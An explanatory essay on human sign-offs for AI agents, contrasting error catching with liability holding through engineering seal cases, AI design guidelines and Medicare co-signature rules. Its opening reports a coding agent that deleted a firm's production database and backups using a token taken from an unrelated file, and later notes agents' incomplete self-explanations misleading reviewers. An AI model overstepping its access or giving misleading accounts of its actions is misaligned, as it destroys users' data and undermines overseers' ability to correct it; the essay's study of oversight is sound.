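# Human sign-off in the oversight of AI agents: catching errors versus holding liability

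## What a human sign-off is for

A human sign-off is a person's recorded approval, without which a piece of work or an action may not go ahead. Engineers seal drawings, senior physicians countersign what trainees write, and lawyers sign court filings. People have recently begun to sign off on the actions of AI agents too. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's infocomm regulator, describes agents as systems that plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal set by a user. Most current agents are language models connected to tools, so they can change files, run code or make payments. Often an agent works by itself until it reaches a step that someone has marked as serious. It then shows a permission prompt, a request that a person approve that one action, and waits.

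Deleting a database is one of IMDA's examples of such a step, and a realistic one. According to the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry, on 24 April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a firm that runs software for car rental companies. According to Aquino (2026), in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, the agent was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. It hit a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at the firm's hosting provider. It found the access token it needed in a file unrelated to the job. Baba Aissa (2026), in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »*, reported that three months of customer data were deleted in nine seconds. The company later recovered the data.

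If the agent had been required to ask first, the prompt would have named a storage volume and offered two buttons. PocketOS could have wanted a person to answer it either to catch an error or to hold liability for the decision, which are quite different reasons.

Requiring a person to approve the deletion could have served two purposes. The first is error catching, which means finding and stopping mistakes before they take effect. The person might have noticed that the volume held live customer data and refused. The second is liability holding, which means fixing in advance who will face the legal, financial or professional consequences if the work proves wrong. After the incident the founder, Jer Crane, publicly blamed the makers of the tools, and much of the internet blamed Crane. (The headline of Baba Aissa's article translates as "It's entirely this guy's fault".) A named approval would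 have narrowed that dispute considerably, even if the signer had approved the deletion without reading the request.

People who write rules about human review tend to conflate catching errors with holding liability. IMDA presents its approval checkpoints as a way to make humans "meaningfully accountable", but it recommends them for high-stakes or irreversible actions, where the reviewer is evidently also meant to stop bad ones. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) list nine roles a human might play in an automated process, including correcting errors and carrying accountability, and complain that policymakers rarely say which they have in mind. Unless the role is specified, nobody can tell whether the reviewer is fulfilling it. They also explain that the two roles are easily confused because the reviewer is usually the last person able to change the outcome, so people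 naturally expect the reviewer both to correct errors and to take the blame.

### What each purpose needs

To catch errors, a person needs time, evidence, competence, independence and the power to refuse. Time can be scarce because agents can produce long logs even for simple tasks. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a primer from the research institute Data & Society, describes a test in which five cooperating agents answered a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages, producing a 7,230-word log that would take about half an hour to read.

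Catching an error can take both evidence and competence, as a case from the primer's fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory shows. Researchers there asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies walked with a light on and with it off. The accepted method is to average each fly's speeds and then average across the group. The agent instead used a single fly to represent all of them. That fly happened to be close to the group average, so the final numbers fell within tolerance, and anyone who checked only the output would have approved it. The team found the fault because it had a record of the agent's steps and knew what the steps should have been.

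A reviewer is less independent when their evidence comes from the agent they are reviewing. An agent's explanation of its actions is short and readable, but Passi and Singh warn that such accounts are often incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect. A reviewer also has much less power to refuse if they must first persuade a manager. Passi and Singh want organisations to specify in advance who can halt an agent, revoke its credentials or demand a rerun.

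A person who signs off to hold liability needs a known identity, a legal duty, and either the means to pay or a licence to lose. A click from a shared administrator account doesn't identify the signer, and a signer with no assets and no profession can neither pay nor lose a licence. None of these requirements involves checking the agent's work. Close to a pure example is the US aviation rule that the pilot in command "is directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to," the operation of the aircraft. The anthropologist Elish (2019) notes in *Moral Crumple Zones* that this rule has stood for decades, and that courts have upheld it, while software took over most of the flying.

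### One without the other

The fruit-fly researchers caught an error, though they had little or no liability. If they had missed it, a benchmark would have been slightly wrong, and no court or licensing board would have asked them to explain.

A human role can also assign liability without catching errors. In August 2017 the US destroyer John S. McCain collided with another vessel, and ten sailors died. Crootof and colleagues recount that the ship's new navigation system had proved prone to errors, so the captain chose to run it in manual mode, unaware that this removed safeguards and let helmsmen transfer steering control to one another without knowing it. A notice showed which station was steering, but in type so small that neither helmsman registered it. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the same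 system on its destroyers. The captain's command was not a signature on a form, but it made him liable as a signature can, and it did not prevent the collision.

A sign-off can also look effective from the outside while failing to catch errors. Crootof and colleagues describe "stand-in" roles, in which a person serves mainly as proof that somebody did something about the risk, and they suspect that many humans in the loop now fill such roles. When a stand-in's job is to give approvals, the result is an empty review, meaning a sign-off without an examination that could find the errors it is supposed to cover. An empty review may still fully serve the purpose of holding liability.

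### The arithmetic of catching

Error catching has a natural measure. The catch rate is the share of the errors reaching a checkpoint that the checkpoint stops. The harm that gets past it is then:

number of items × error rate × (1 − catch rate) × harm per error

Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions a month and 2% of them are wrong. If a reviewer stops 80% of these 200 errors and each one that gets through costs $500, the remaining 40 cost $20,000 a month. With no reviewer, or one who approves actions without checking them, the errors cost $100,000 a month.

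The signer's liability determines who bears the $20,000, so it does not appear in this sum. It could affect the total indirectly if the prospect of paying makes the signer check more carefully, which would raise the catch rate, but that would need to be tested.

The formula leaves out the reviewer's wages and the harm done by refusing actions that were fine. The average harm per error can also mislead badly when most errors are typing mistakes and one is a deleted production database, so it makes more sense to calculate separately for each kind of action. Reserving approval for irreversible actions, as IMDA suggests, focuses the reviewer's attention where the average harm per error is largest.

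The catch rate is also easy to confuse with the accuracy of the final decisions. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS that, without human involvement, accused benefit claimants of fraud and began taking money from the wages and tax refunds of those who did not respond. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found 93% of these determinations wrong, compared with 44% of those a human had reviewed. The error rate was roughly half as high with review, but the reviewers could have caught far more than half of the false accusations. Suppose that only 7 of 100 accusations are sound. If reviewers let all 7 stand, and 44% of everything they let stand was wrong, then they missed only five or six of the 93 false accusations, a catch rate of about 94%. This is not an estimate of how good Michigan's reviewers were, because the two groups of cases may well have differed.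 But it shows that when a system is wrong often enough, reviewers can catch nearly all of its errors and still approve decisions that are wrong almost half the time.

### Automation bias

The catch rate, treated so far as a fixed number, varies in practice, partly with the machine's own record. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it as one would check a person's. In *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, describes it as over-trust in an automated system "that has performed reliably in the past".

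The last part of that definition matters most for agents. Passi and Singh argue that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because reviewers grow complacent and failures become harder to notice. In the invented example above, suppose a better model halves the error rate to 1%, and the reviewer, seeing fewer errors, becomes less careful and catches 60% of them instead of 80%. The agent now makes 100 errors and 40 get through, as many as before, so the company's losses are unchanged.

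Asking for more approvals may not solve the problem. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that handles a research leader's correspondence at dozens of items an hour. If the leader reviews each action properly, the agent saves no effort and there is no reason to have it. IMDA's response is to audit the reviewers as well as the agent. The 2026 revision of its framework added practices such as monitoring how often people override the agent and how quickly they respond, which at least makes it possible to spot a reviewer who approves everything within two seconds.

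### Ways of answering for harm

Holding liability depends on a handful of legal ideas that work quite differently, and it has no single measure like the catch rate.

Negligence is the failure to take the care that a reasonable person in the same position would have taken, where the failure harms someone to whom that care was owed. Courts hold professionals to the standard of a competent member of their profession. A signer's liability for negligence therefore depends, at least in principle, on whether they checked properly and what a proper check would have found. A signer who checked properly but missed a well-hidden error may not be liable.

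Vicarious liability means being legally responsible for another's fault. Usually, an employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Someone harmed by a clerk's wrongful sign-off can therefore recover damages from the employer, even if the clerk could not afford to pay them.

A nondelegable duty goes further. Someone who takes reasonable care in hiring an independent contractor is ordinarily not liable for the contractor's mistakes, but the holder of a nondelegable duty is, however carefully they chose the contractor. Baum and colleagues defend a similar principle in ethics, which they call strict moral answerability. They argue that a person who sets an agent to work must answer for what it does, regardless of fault, because that person had the chance to take precautions beforehand. This is a moral claim and does not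 by itself determine who pays damages.

Professional discipline is separate from lawsuits. A licensing board can reprimand, suspend or strike off a member, and it can generally act even if nobody has suffered a loss. It can therefore penalize signers who have no money to pay damages, though it does not compensate victims. One bad signature can lead to a negligence suit against the signer, a vicarious liability claim against the employer and a complaint to the board, all at the same time.

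None of these rules guarantees that liability lands on whoever could best have prevented the harm. *Humans Outside the Loop* argues that gaps in negligence and product liability law, including contract terms that limit liability, distance the organisations that create AI products from the harm those products do. It proposes shifting liability from the humans in the loop to those outside it. Crootof and colleagues observe that US judges now regularly assign liability for accidents involving robots to the person in the loop.

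### The moral crumple zone

Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system's failure despite having had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, this person absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots who had spent most of their careers monitoring automation suddenly had to fly by hand. They made a basic error and did not recover from it. News reports concentrated on the pilots and mentioned only far down that Airbus had already recognised the icing problem and begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on that aircraft. Elish objects to this focus on the pilots, without claiming that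 they flew well.

Another example, close to a permission prompt, is Tesla's 2015 proposal that a driver "sign off" on each automatic lane change by clicking the turn signal. A driver who looks over a shoulder first might catch a car in the blind spot, but the click approves the manoeuvre even if the driver hasn't looked.

Elish writes about moral crumple zones in terms of public perceptions of blame and explicitly excludes legal liability from the article's scope, so a person who serves as a moral crumple zone is not necessarily a defendant. Some accidents don't produce a moral crumple zone at all. When the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, blame went to the manufacturer and its software, partly because months of inquiry had come before the publicity.

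Crootof and colleagues say that holding the signer responsible may be legitimate if that person has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. An error catcher needs nearly the same things. Someone can be held liable without them, as the captain of the McCain was, but an individual in that position has a strong grievance. A company that knowingly accepts the liability, prices it and insures against it has a much weaker grievance, and it can at least pay the victims.

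*The Oversight Fallacy* argues that users of AI agents are ending up in the captain's position. When OpenAI announced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users "you're always in control", since the agent would ask permission before consequential actions. Passi and Singh reply that a person can intervene usefully only if they know the system well enough, can see enough of what it is doing and have real control over it. In the products they observed, builders put most of their effort into the intervention itself, because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done. Users are therefore relied on to keep the agent safe without the authority or resources to do so.

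Their fieldwork is narrow, and it did not study permission prompts. The laboratory team examined outputs and logs after each run had finished, with no agent waiting for an answer. Still, these were experts with the full record, whose main task was finding faults, and they too missed the single-fly shortcut at first. Someone answering a live prompt in the middle of other work usually has less expertise, less of the record and less attention to give to finding faults.

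## The engineer's seal: the Hyatt Regency collapse and the Bird case

A structural engineer who seals a drawing has years of training, the full set of plans and the authority to send the work back, which a person answering a permission prompt tends to lack. If any sign-off can both catch errors and hold liability, the engineer's should. The seal is a stamp that identifies a licensed engineer, and Missouri law treats it as equivalent to a signature. Two Missouri cases depended on what the seal means. One arose from the Hyatt Regency collapse, which killed 114 people, and the other from a dispute over a $17,000 invoice.

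### How the walkways fell

On 17 July 1981, between 1,500 and 2,000 people were in the lobby of the Hyatt Regency Hotel in Kansas City when two suspended walkways collapsed, killing 114 people and injuring at least 186. According to the findings in the Missouri Court of Appeals' *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988), the walkways fell because of a steel connection that, in effect, nobody had designed.

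Three walkways crossed the hotel's atrium, with the fourth-floor walkway directly above the second-floor one. In the original design, six steel rods, three on each side, ran from the atrium roof down through both. Each walkway rested on the rods at its own six connections, where a rod met a steel box beam, so the second-floor walkway did not hang from the fourth-floor one.

Jack Gillum, president of the structural engineering firm G.C.E. International, put his seal on the structural drawings. His employee Daniel Duncan, also a licensed engineer, ran the project from day to day. Havens Steel Company fabricated the steel parts. By custom, a structural engineer may leave the design of a connection to the fabricator, but the drawings have to make this clear. Duncan later testified that he had meant Havens to design the walkway connections. But his drawings made them look finished and omitted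 load figures that had appeared on his preliminary sketches, so Havens assumed that the engineer had already designed them. Rechtien (2014), an engineer and lawyer, points out in *The Hyatt Regency Disaster Revisited* that either side could have designed the connections, but neither did because of the ambiguity.

Havens then ran into fabrication problems and proposed using two sets of rods. The first set would run from the roof to the fourth-floor walkway and stop there. The second would hang the second-floor walkway from the fourth. The total weight on the roof stayed the same, but the fourth-floor connections now had to carry both walkways. If P is the load that one walkway puts on each of its connections, the loads compare like this:

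| Part | One-rod design | Two-rod design |
|---|---|---|
| Rod from roof to fourth floor | 2P | 2P |
| Fourth-floor connection | P | **2P** |
| Rod from fourth floor to second floor | P | P |
| Second-floor connection | P | P |

It is like two people hanging from one rope, each supporting their own weight. If the lower person lets go and grabs the upper one's ankles, the rope carries the same weight as before, but the upper person's hands now support both people.

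The two walkways together weighed 142,000 pounds. If they were equally heavy and spread their weight evenly, P was about 12,000 pounds with nobody on them, so the change raised the load on each fourth-floor connection to about 24,000 pounds.

The National Bureau of Standards, the federal agency that investigated, found that the connection as first designed had 60% of the capacity that the city's building code required. As built, it had 31%, roughly as expected from doubling the load on the same piece of steel. The connections on all three walkways violated the code even on the original drawings, so the two-rod change was not the only fault. The third-floor walkway, which stayed up, had a "high probability" of failing during the building's life. If one connection failed, the others could not take over its load, and the whole walkway would fall.

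### The chances to catch it

Several people had an opportunity to find the problem. When Havens proposed the second set of rods, one of the architects asked Duncan whether the arrangement was sound. Duncan said it was, without having done the necessary calculations. (He testified that he had made one of them, a check on shear in the steel, but the firm's files contained no record of it.)

Havens next sent its shop drawings, the detailed drawings a fabricator uses to cut and assemble the steel. G.C.E.'s procedures called for a detailed check of every connection of this kind. A G.C.E. technician checked the sizes and materials, then asked Duncan about the strength of the rods and the change from one rod to two. Duncan replied that the new arrangement was "basically the same as the one rod concept." He didn't review the fourth-floor connection or work out from the drawings how it would look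 when assembled. Duncan and Gillum approved the shop drawings.

Poor workmanship caused the atrium roof to collapse during construction. While investigating, the engineers found errors in some of their other drawings for the atrium, and the owner paid them extra to check the design of the whole atrium. Gillum promised that "he would personally look at every connection in the hotel." The firm wrote in its report that "we then checked the suspended bridges and found them to be satisfactory." But the engineers had checked only the roof steel. The walkways fell about a year after the hotel was finished.

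The technician, who came closest to catching the error, had the least authority of anyone involved. He could raise a question but could not hold up the drawings once Duncan had answered it. Duncan and Gillum had that power and the competence to use it, but they never did the examination. The paid recheck also lacked independence, since the firm was checking its own work.

The Hyatt collapse shows that a licensed engineer can approve a design without meaningfully reviewing it, even when a failure would obviously kill people. It can't establish how often engineers catch mistakes before sealing drawings, because it is a single case and courts don't write opinions about the mistakes engineers catch in time.

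### What Gillum took on with the seal

In 1984 Missouri's licensing board for engineers brought a complaint against Duncan, Gillum and the firm. After a 27-day hearing, a state commission found all three subject to discipline in a 442-page decision, and the board revoked their certificates. The Missouri Court of Appeals upheld the revocations in 1988. It set aside only one finding, about Gillum's part in the atrium recheck, because the board had never charged him with it.

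The commission found Duncan grossly negligent in preparing the structural drawing and in failing to review the shop drawings. It also found him guilty of misconduct for assuring the architects that the two-rod connection was safe when he had no basis for knowing. Gross negligence here meant "conscious indifference to a professional duty", which is worse than an ordinary mistake.

Gillum had done much less of the work, and there were two separate grounds against him. The first was vicarious. By sealing the structural drawings, he had made himself answerable for what Duncan did and failed to do, and this would have applied even if Gillum had studied every line. The second was personal. The commission found him grossly negligent because he had sealed the drawing showing the connections without reviewing it or making sure that anyone else had.

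The engineers mainly argued that relying on Havens was not negligent because the profession routinely relied on fabricators to design connections. The court answered that a custom cannot override a statute. Under Missouri's licensing law at the time, an engineer who sealed any of the plans was responsible for the "whole" engineering project, unless the engineer attached a signed and sealed statement disclaiming particular documents. Gillum had attached no such statement, so he was responsible even for shop drawings that another company produced after he had applied the seal.

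The court had a practical reason for refusing to let responsibility pass to the fabricator. Missouri exempted the employees of steel fabricators from licensing. If an engineer could hand the duty to them along with the task, it would land on people whom the board had no power to discipline. The court called the engineer's duty nondelegable, and described the whole statute as a way of placing responsibility on "a known and identified certificated engineer". On this view the engineer accepts that responsibility in exchange for the right to practise, and the fee pays for it. (G.C.E.'s fee for the hotel was $247,500.)

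Gillum objected to this arrangement in his testimony. He said that the fabricator's employees did not work under his direction, and that without authority over them he could not accept responsibility for what they did. This resembles the blame without control that Elish calls a moral crumple zone, but the complaint is weak in Gillum's case. He could not tell Havens's staff how to draw, but his firm received the shop drawings for approval and could have rejected them. He could also have disclaimed them in writing. The captain of the McCain had no comparable way to decline responsibility for the ship's steering system.

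The court also refused to excuse the engineers' harmless errors. Their drawings had specified ordinary steel for rods that needed high-strength steel, but the rods held and the connections failed. A licensing board, unlike a person suing for negligence, does not have to show that an error caused an injury. The engineers had breached their duty by the time their approved design went into the building, and they were open to discipline "whether or not any collapse subsequently occurred."

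Ordinary negligence is enough to win damages in a civil suit, but it was not enough for the board to discipline an engineer under Missouri's statute. The court decided who was professionally responsible for the walkways and left compensation to other proceedings.

The court held that the care an engineer owes rises in proportion to the harm the design could do. This is a sensible rule, and it counted against engineers responsible for 35-ton walkways over a crowded lobby. It is hard to say how severely the court would have treated the same conduct in a lower-risk building. Rechtien suspects that the scale of the disaster also influenced the result. Strictly, it should not have, because the discipline did not depend on the collapse.

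### Bird and the architect's plans

The second case had no victims, and no one alleged any errors. In 2001 the construction company Landmark Builders hired an architect to design a warehouse and office in Independence, Missouri. The architect made changes that the city's planning commission wanted, billed Landmark an extra $17,000, and refused to seal the plans until the company paid. Landmark hired an engineer, Bruce Bird, instead. He did structural and storm-water calculations, revised the roof structure, moved a doorway, and sealed every page, including many that were largely the architect's work.

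The architect complained to the board. Missouri's statute requires engineers to seal documents prepared by them or under their "immediate personal supervision", and Bird had never supervised the architect. The board ordered a three-year suspension followed by a year of probation, but a court put the order on hold while Bird appealed.

The Supreme Court of Missouri's *Bruce F. Bird, P.E., Respondent, v. Missouri Board of Architects* (2008) reversed the decision. The court wrote that the statute "only allocates personal responsibility". The statute did not require everything under a seal to be the work of the engineer or supervised staff. The court read the supervision rule as protecting the public from the work of unlicensed subordinates, such as draftsmen, not as requiring one licensed professional to supervise another. Bird could have marked the architect's parts and disclaimed them. Because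 he hadn't, he was responsible for everything under his seal, and he accepted that.

Under the court's opinion, an engineer who seals plans must review them as well as accept liability for them. Read alone, the phrase about allocating responsibility would let an engineer stamp a stranger's plans unread if he was willing to take the consequences, but the court also said that the statute imposes a duty to ensure the quality of the work. It held that Bird had "prepared" the plans, as the statute demands, because he had gone through them thoroughly. Nothing in the record suggested that he had failed to check and recalculate the architect's figures where appropriate. The court distinguished the Hyatt engineers because their fault was leaving drawings unreviewed, not failing to supervise the people who drew them.

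If Bird had sealed the same sound plans without opening them, the building would have been just as safe, and he would have been just as liable for any defect. Under the court's reasoning, he would probably still have broken the rule, because he would not have "prepared" anything. The Hyatt decision supports this reading, since Gillum's failure to review was itself a ground for discipline.

The Hyatt engineers came before the board because their walkways fell, and Bird because an architect wanted to be paid. Neither case began with someone checking whether the engineer had read the sealed drawings, and in practice it is hard to see who would otherwise have found out.

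The Supreme Court of Missouri did connect the two purposes. It said that personal liability serves public safety by "providing extra incentive for licensees to guarantee their work." In the terms of the earlier arithmetic, liability is supposed to raise the catch rate. That is plausible, but the court cited no evidence for it, and Gillum's case does not fit it well. He bore full personal liability and still sealed the drawing without reviewing it. He told the commission under oath that he did not think the seal covered the fabricator's work. That may be part of the explanation, since liability gives an engineer little incentive to check work he doesn't think he is signing for.

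### Responsible charge

Licensing rules try to ensure that engineers review what they seal by requiring responsible charge, which means that an engineer must have direct control and personal knowledge of the work before sealing it. The state transportation department summarises North Carolina's unusually concrete version in ethics training (NCDOT, 2026). Engineers must directly control and supervise the work they certify. They must have the authority to change or reject it while it is in progress, and must use that authority throughout its development. They must also know the project's limits and special requirements, and be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions.

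This is a demanding standard for a sign-off. Its last element is the easiest to test, because an investigator can ask an engineer why the hanger rods stop at the fourth floor.

The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), a membership body with no power over licences, goes further. Its definition requires active engagement "from conception to completion" and explicitly excludes reviewing documents after someone has prepared them, with no part in their development. Bird's conduct would look doubtful under that definition because the architect had finished most of the design before Bird arrived, although Bird did recalculate and revise rather than only read finished drawings. Missouri's highest court accepted a thorough review after the fact, which the NSPE says is not enough.

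A good argument for the stricter view is that a finished drawing shows what the designer chose, but rarely what the designer assumed or forgot to consider. Duncan's preliminary sketches included load figures that were missing from his final drawings, and somebody following the design as it developed might have noticed the omission. However, an outsider who recalculates everything is less likely to share the designer's blind spots, so a rule that disqualifies such a person makes the review somewhat less independent.

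Engineers commit an offence by sealing work they did not control, even if the work is good. When the Hyatt case arose, it was a misdemeanour in Missouri for engineers to seal plans that neither they nor people under their immediate personal supervision had prepared. Boards still regularly see such cases. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors (2025) disciplined a Houston engineer for, among other things, sealing work outside the permitted categories: work he had done himself, work he had directly supervised, and standard specifications he had reviewed and selected.

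In a case in the US Virgin Islands, an engineer's seal was used on surveys that he had apparently not reviewed at all. According to VI Consortium's *Engineering Board Suspends Licenses After Finding Improper Use of Professional Seal*, the engineer testified that he had no surveyor's licence, had taken no part in the surveys and had never visited the properties. He had only let another man use his seal. That man testified that a student had generated the seal on a computer, with the engineer's name misspelt, and that it was embedded in the template he used for every survey. "Everyone does it," he said. The engineer said he had not known that it was illegal.

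He had at least agreed to lend his name. The State of Oklahoma describes a dispute in which an engineer complained that a firm he had left in 2023 was using his seal on plans he had neither drawn nor authorised. A seal used that way does not even make the named engineer liable, because he never accepted liability. The same problem would arise if an AI agent could apply an engineer's digital seal without asking.

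### Designs drafted by AI

Rules about AI-generated designs have mostly built on the principle of responsible charge. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors has advised that AI software is a tool, and that neither the state's engineering and surveying laws nor the board's rules directly ban its use. That leaves open how an engineer can take responsible charge of work that a machine has done.

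The most specific answer so far is the *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services*, which North Carolina's Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors approved in July 2025. Under the guidelines, an engineer who uses AI must keep direct control of the work, oversee all the data that goes into the system, and "be capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program." Engineers should give the system only data they have verified, and should not use it for projects in which they lack established competence. They should also keep records of inputs, outputs, calculations and validation procedures so that they can demonstrate responsible charge if the board asks.

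NCEES (2025), the national council of state engineering and surveying boards, adopted a vaguer statement on the responsible use of AI, Position Statement 6.10. The full text is attached to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), a letter from the Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors to the state's licensees. Under the statement, licensed professionals keep ultimate responsibility for decisions. They must critically assess what the AI produces and perform "independent checks" before anyone relies on it, and the methods, data sources and assumptions should be documented clearly enough for others to verify the results. Engineers are not required to be able to reproduce the output. The statement is not law. NCEES urges state boards to write their own rules, and the Idaho board tells engineers in its letter that the state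 has not adopted the statement.

NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice* applies the older principles to an invented case. An environmental engineer whose mentor has just retired uses AI to draft a report and a set of plans for groundwater infrastructure. The engineer checks the report carefully against journal articles but gives the plans only a cursory look. The client finds that the plans have misaligned dimensions and lack safety features required by local regulations. The society's ethics board concluded that the engineer acted unethically by sealing the plans without having maintained responsible charge, though using AI to draft them was not unethical in itself.

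The opinion's treatment of the report is more revealing. The ethics board faulted the engineer for uploading the client's confidential data and omitting citations, but accepted that the report was under the engineer's "direction and control" because the review had been thorough. The engineer had supplied the information and refined the prompts, but the AI had written the first draft and most of the checking came afterwards. The board's conclusion is in tension with the society's own statement that review after preparation is not responsible charge. Perhaps prompting counts as involvement in developing the work, but if so, the definition of responsible charge has become much easier to satisfy than it sounds.

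Bird's case doesn't fit very well as a precedent for engineers who want to adopt an AI agent's design after a careful review. The court let Bird rely on an architect's unsupervised work because the architect was also a licensed professional, but it still required direct supervision of unlicensed subordinates. An AI agent has no licence, and no board can discipline it, so it seems closer to an unlicensed draftsman than to the architect.

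### Can the engineer reproduce it?

Whether an engineer can meet North Carolina's test when an agent does most of the design depends on what "reproducing the output" means. A reasonable reading is that the engineer could design something equivalent and derive the important numbers without AI. The engineer could still use conventional analysis software, since the guidelines rule out only AI programs. The test can hardly require an identical drawing, because two competent engineers given the same brief will produce different drawings, and an AI model may well produce different ones on two attempts.

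On that reading, a competent engineer can pass even if the agent did nearly everything, because the test concerns the engineer's ability. The test helps stop people from using AI to work outside their field, but it is much less useful for catching errors. Duncan was a licensed structural engineer who testified that he knew the two-rod arrangement needed a calculation before he approved it. He would very likely have passed a test of whether he could do the calculation, but he apparently never did it.

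Requiring engineers to reproduce the work would catch far more errors but take much longer. Suppose an agent details 300 connections overnight, and an engineer needs 40 minutes to check each one independently. That comes to 200 hours, or five working weeks, which removes much of the reason for using the agent. But many connections in a building are copies of one another, and few are as dangerous as the Hyatt's. If 12 of the 300 are both distinct and critical, recalculating those takes a single day. This would follow the Missouri court's rule that care should rise with the potential for harm. The engineer would have to choose the 12, because an agent that missed a doubled load might also fail to list that connection as critical.

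A Missouri rule for a similar problem could serve as a model. Since 2003, the state has let an engineer take over a project from one who is no longer available, provided that the successor performs all the professional services again and builds a complete design file, with calculations and building code research. The successor does not have to redo the drafting. If the same rule applied to an AI agent's work, an engineer could keep the agent's drawings but would have to redo the engineering.

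Direct control may be the harder requirement to meet when an agent does the design work. North Carolina expects the engineer to examine and direct the work throughout its development. An engineer who gives an agent a brief and reviews the finished design the next morning has not done that, however good the review is. An engineer who chooses the structural system, sets the loads, and has the agent stop for approval before changing how any load reaches the ground has a much better claim to have directed the work. Havens's proposal for a second set of rods is the sort of change that should trigger such a stop, and in Kansas City it did, but Duncan approved the change.

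The record-keeping provisions may matter more than the reproduction test, because a board can more easily ask to see a calculation than find out what an engineer was capable of on a given day. The missing shear calculation in G.C.E.'s files counted against Duncan, and an engineer who seals an agent's design with no independent calculations on file would have the same problem.

If an engineering board has disciplined anyone for sealing an AI's design, the case is not widely known. The US patent office, however, has reprimanded an attorney over citations that an AI invented, as Nikolaidis (2026) reported in *USPTO Issues Its First AI-Predicated Discipline Order Involving Hallucinated Cites*. In NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* (2026), Chantell Cornett, a public member of Arizona's licensing board, proposes that investigators ask whether AI was the right tool, whether the engineer used it properly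 and under professional oversight, and whether the engineer accepted full responsibility for the result. She would have them set aside whether the engineer used AI at all. A seal on the drawing shows only that the engineer accepted responsibility. Cornett advises firms to start by using AI for scheduling and correspondence, not for work that an engineer must sign.

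## The physician's co-signature

A doctor who signs someone else's note takes on a much less definite responsibility than a Missouri engineer who seals a drawing, who answers for all of it unless he disclaims part of it in writing. In US hospitals, senior physicians routinely co-sign the notes of residents, who are doctors still training in a specialty. They also co-sign for physician assistants (PAs) and nurse practitioners, who examine, diagnose and prescribe but are not doctors. The co-signature may show that the physician supervised the care, complete the record, or support a bill, and physicians are often unsure which. Relias Media, a publisher for clinicians, quotes one specialist as saying that emergency physicians generally aren't fully aware of what is expected of them when they sign a PA's chart.

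In an emergency department, the co-signature often isn't a sign-off in the strict sense, because only the paperwork has to wait for it. The medical writer Kusterbeck reports that a chart is incomplete until the supervising physician signs it, and that physicians short of time commonly use a stock sentence saying they reviewed the physician assistant's (PA's) note and agree. Some sign on the next shift or days later, when the patient has usually gone home. The emergency physicians' professional college, ACEP, instead wants the supervisor to have a "real-time opportunity to be involved" in the care of every patient whom a PA or nurse practitioner sees, which would at least give the physician a chance to stop a mistake.

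### What Medicare pays for

The strictest rules about what a co-signature must state concern payment. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some disabled people, pays teaching hospitals part of the salaries of residents and of the physicians who train them. It also pays physicians separately for treating patients. If a physician bills for an examination that a resident did alone, Medicare may pay for the same work twice. GAO's *Medicare* (1998), a report by Congress's auditors, describes this as a longstanding concern.

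The current rule is section 415.172 of the federal health regulations, which the government publishes on its eCFR site. When a resident takes part in a service, Medicare pays the physician's fee only if a teaching physician was present for the "key portion". That section and its neighbours set different requirements for different services:

| Service involving a resident | What the teaching physician must do |
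|---|---|
| Surgery and other high-risk or complex procedures | Be present for all critical portions and immediately available throughout, though not present while residents open and close the surgical field |
| Procedures through an endoscope | Be present for the entire viewing |
| Most visits and consultations | Be present in person for the part that determines the level of service billed |
| Psychiatric care | Observe the service, if only through a one-way mirror or by video |
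| Reading scans and other diagnostic tests | Interpret the test or review the resident's interpretation |
| Simpler visits in certain clinics | Stay close by with no other duties, direct at most four residents, and review each case during or immediately after the visit |

At training sites outside metropolitan areas, live video can often replace presence in the room.

The patient's record must also identify at least the service, the teaching physician's participation in it, and whether the physician was physically present, according to *Teaching Physicians*, guidance from Palmetto GBA, a company that processes Medicare claims. A countersignature alone establishes none of this, because it looks the same whether or not the physician saw the patient. According to AAPC, an organisation for medical coders, Medicare also rejects notes such as "Agree with above" and "Rounded, Reviewed, Agree".

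A sentence like "I examined the patient with the resident and agree that she needs a CT scan" comes much closer to what Medicare requires. It is an attestation, a signed statement of what the signer did. The physician doesn't have to write out the whole examination again. *E/M Service Documentation Provided by Students* (2018), from Medicare's administrator, CMS, reduced the paperwork further by letting teaching physicians verify a student's notes instead of rewriting them.

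Physicians may insert the attestation with a macro, a command that produces preset text, although Medicare does not accept a record in which both the resident and the teaching physician used only macros. Inserting a preset sentence takes no more effort than signing, so the sentence is fairly weak evidence that the physician was in the room. But it is a definite claim that an investigator can check against an operating-room log or the physician's schedule.

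Getting that claim wrong can be expensive. Under the False Claims Act, as GAO described it in 1998, anyone who knowingly submitted a false claim to the government owed three times the damages plus $5,000 to $10,000 per claim. "Knowingly" included reckless disregard for the truth. A physician who signs the attestation therefore takes on liability to the government over the payment. The attestation doesn't settle whether the physician must compensate a patient for a missed diagnosis.

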